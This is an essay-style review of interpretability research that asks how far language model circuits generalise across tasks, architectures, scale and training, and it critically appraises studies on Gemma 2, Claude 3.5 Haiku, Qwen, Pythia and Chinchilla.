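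Differences between circuits mean more when the model's behaviour differs too. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, it ranked all the connections in Gemma 2 2B by importance, then grouped the subtasks with similar rankings. This produced about five families, such as sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. The number of families depended on how similar the rankings had to be, with a looser threshold putting all 64 subtasks in one group and a very strict one leaving each by itself.

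The model's accuracy gives a better reason to take the families seriously. A model with a single method for addition should be equally accurate whichever number comes first. Gemma 2 2B got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first. Its accuracy fell from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% when the second number had seven digits. In both comparisons, the two subtasks belonged to different families. This doesn't prove that the change of circuit caused the errors, since the unfamiliarity of some sums could affect both the circuit and the accuracy.

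Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions that contained only "not" and a truth value. Adding parentheses to these expressions does not change the answer, but it changed which connections mattered and cut the model's performance by 40%. A change of circuit would be desirable where parentheses can change the answer, so circuits should be consistent only across inputs that require the same computation.

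### How often tracing a prompt succeeds

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed tasks by explaining one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a transcoder with 30 million features, then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. They mapped these influences in an attribution graph for each prompt, grouped related features by hand, and checked the main steps by suppressing those features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

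Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is a rough personal judgement about prompts they picked themselves, so it doesn't estimate the success rate on ordinary text. They also write that even their best cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Almost every graph showed several mechanisms working in parallel. On the Dallas question that Arora and colleagues also studied, for example, one path went through Texas and another led directly from Dallas to Austin.

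Researchers often can't tell whether a mechanism is absent from the model or their method failed to detect it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it often chose a rhyming word before starting the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word. The graphs also didn't explain how the model's attention patterns formed, so they couldn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. A later extension of the method covers attention.

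In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used less convenient prompts, collecting 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They asked why the model had scored a wrong token higher than a better one. They kept a failure only if replacing a single token fixed it and the model had scored the wrong token clearly higher. By my count from their figures, about 21% of the failures met both conditions, ranging from 17% for long tasks with software tools to 41% for mathematics.

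For most of these cases outside mathematics, a map of the most influential input words was enough to suggest a cause. One model used a comma despite an instruction not to use any, and the map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had done little to prevent this. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but got the next digit wrong.

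Comparing the 21% with Lindsey and colleagues' quarter can't show whether circuit tracing improved between 2025 and 2026. The 21% is the share of failures in which one token was decisive, counted before anyone tried to explain them. The explanations were also less demanding, because they listed influential words without describing the computation between those words and the output.

### Separate circuits for language and arithmetic

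Li and Subramani's results suggest that unrelated tasks use mostly the same components, but Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic. Their paper, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, covers ten tasks in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, and tests how well each task's circuit performs the other tasks.

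Kisako and colleagues used tasks that separate what the model has to do from how the prompt looks. The model used similar circuits to calculate sums written in digits, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and the same kind of sums written in words. It needed a different circuit to spell out a sum without calculating it, even though the input was the same. Circuits for grammatical tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, generally did poorly on arithmetic, and arithmetic circuits did poorly on grammar. Finding the innermost phrase of a sentence and finding the first operation in a sum both depend on nested structure, but neither task's circuit could do the other task.

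These findings are compatible with Li and Subramani's because the two groups measured different things. Kisako and colleagues compared connections, and two circuits can contain the same MLP layers but connect them differently. They also tested whether a circuit could perform a task alone, whereas Li and Subramani tested what broke when it was removed. Removing an MLP layer that every task needs harms all of them, so the layer looks unspecific, but it can't perform any of the tasks by itself.

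Kisako and colleagues also checked whether tasks group the same way in different models. They grouped each model's tasks by how well the circuits transferred, then compared the groupings on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The average across pairs of models was between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on the number of groups. This is moderate agreement, and it could occur even if the models had different circuits. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in ability, since the smallest Qwen3 model got only 43% of the subject-verb questions right.

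### Heads that share keys and values

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's attention design affects its circuits more than the model's size does. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with several others, which saves memory when the model generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads in four groups of seven.

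Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. On each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until each model had lost 80% of its performance. The table lists how many ablations this took, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
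|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing repeated sequences | No working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that every model in the family knew | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

If shared keys and values concentrate circuits in this way, large modern models could be easier to explain than small old ones, because most of them use some form of sharing. But Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokens and training methods, any of which could explain the gap. On the factual task, Venkatesh also gave Pythia sentences to complete but Qwen2.5 questions to answer. The gap was much smaller on indirect objects, where both families had the same kind of prompt. Venkatesh's text also gives eight ablations, not one, for facts in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

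Ablating a head also removes more from a model whose heads share values. Venkatesh ablated heads by setting their values to zero, and in Qwen2.5 each group of heads shares the same values. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B can therefore disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh had to ablate in the largest Pythia model. By that count, the Qwen2.5 circuit for repeated sequences may not be more concentrated than Pythia's.

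This can't explain why a single ablation had the same effect as 93, but the head responsible may not be specific to these tasks. In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for facts and for indirect objects was in the first layer. Ablating a head that prepares the input for all later layers would give the same result on any task. Venkatesh showed that ablating other heads did little damage, but not that the decisive head was specific to these tasks. Finding a bottleneck also doesn't explain what it computes.

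Venkatesh also reports that the Qwen2.5 circuits were more stable, because the same heads mattered for the facts each model knew and for the easier facts the whole family knew. But these shared facts made up 70 to 86% of what each Qwen2.5 model knew, compared with 24% for the largest Pythia model and 32% for the middle one. The smallest Pythia model, where the share was 92%, needed 135 ablations for each set of facts. The apparent stability may therefore come from testing Qwen2.5 on mostly the same facts twice.

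Rai and colleagues found a clear case of instability in Qwen2.5-7B itself. Their circuit for naming the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the model had to name the eighth object. Venkatesh acknowledges that a proper test of Venkatesh's idea would require two models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values.

### Larger models and longer training

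The best-known attempt to find a circuit in a much larger model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which Hendrycks cites against the field. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They focused on how the model goes from identifying the correct answer to giving its letter.

The usual methods, including activation patching, still worked at that size. Lieberum and colleagues identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that directly affected the choice of letter. Some heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item", and a much smaller version of their queries and keys worked as well as the original on ordinary questions. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account explained only part of what the heads did.

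Tigges, Hanna and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They followed circuits for simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes acquired the same kinds of heads after similar amounts of training, though larger models tended to have larger circuits. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same. A description of the algorithm could therefore remain true during training even if a list of the particular heads went out of date.

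Li and Subramani's results for OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published training checkpoints, fit this distinction. Its circuits were most consistent between examples during the first 32 billion tokens of training and became less so afterwards. They measured whether the same parts recurred, not what those parts did, so a stable algorithm could produce the same decline if it used different parts on different examples. The model's accuracy was also close to chance for most of training, so the early circuits had little behaviour to explain.

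An explanation of a small model can also fail to apply to a larger one because the larger model behaves differently. Tan and colleagues ran larger Qwen3 models on prompts where the smallest had failed to follow instructions. The larger models usually preferred the right token, and the words of the instruction had more influence on their choice. Even a correct account of how the smallest model overlooks instructions would therefore not describe the larger ones.

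*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, January 2026) reports circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method traces transcoder features and uses a second neural network to decide which ones to keep. For addition modulo 113, the paper reports that a 49-feature circuit preserved 97% of GPT-2 small's performance and a 347-feature circuit preserved 82% of Llama-70B's. If these figures were sound, they would suggest that circuits grow far more slowly than models do.

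The study's design gives little reason to trust these results. The 97% is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, but Uddin and colleagues don't report the full model's accuracy. GPT-2 small is unlikely to be good at addition modulo 113. If it were right only 1% of the time, about as often as guessing, a circuit that preserved 97% of that accuracy would explain nothing. They also left out attention, which a transformer needs to combine the two numbers.

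Other details are hard to reconcile with the method. Uddin and colleagues say that the features follow waves with frequencies corresponding to divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself. For GPT-2 small, they compare their method with an exhaustive search that they say took four hours, but even 60 features have more than a billion billion possible combinations. They concede that people may be unable to follow a circuit with 347 features and 8,923 connections. The study therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence from Chinchilla on whether models of that size contain clean circuits.

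### Limits from the task, the architecture and the method

Some circuits fail to generalise because people and models divide up tasks differently. To a person, adding a short number to a long one is the same task in either order. Gemma 2 2B uses different connections for the two orders and makes a different number of mistakes on each, so the division seems to exist in the model. A better search method would not remove the division, and a full explanation would have to cover each case.

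There is less evidence that architecture imposes a limit. Attention heads that share keys and values are harder to study separately, because changing the values for one head changes them for its whole group. Without matched models to compare, we don't know whether this sharing also makes circuits simpler.

When researchers search the same model for the same task and get different circuits, the difference must come from the method. In Li and Subramani's comparison of two scoring methods, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. With integrated gradients alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

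This makes it risky to conclude that a model uses different mechanisms just because its circuits contain different parts. Comparing circuits by what their parts do would be fairer, since the work on training found that algorithms stayed stable while the heads carrying them out changed. But someone has to work out what the parts do in each circuit, while a program can count shared parts across thousands of examples. Most of the large-scale evidence on generality is therefore about which parts a model uses, and much less is about whether it computes its answers in the same way.
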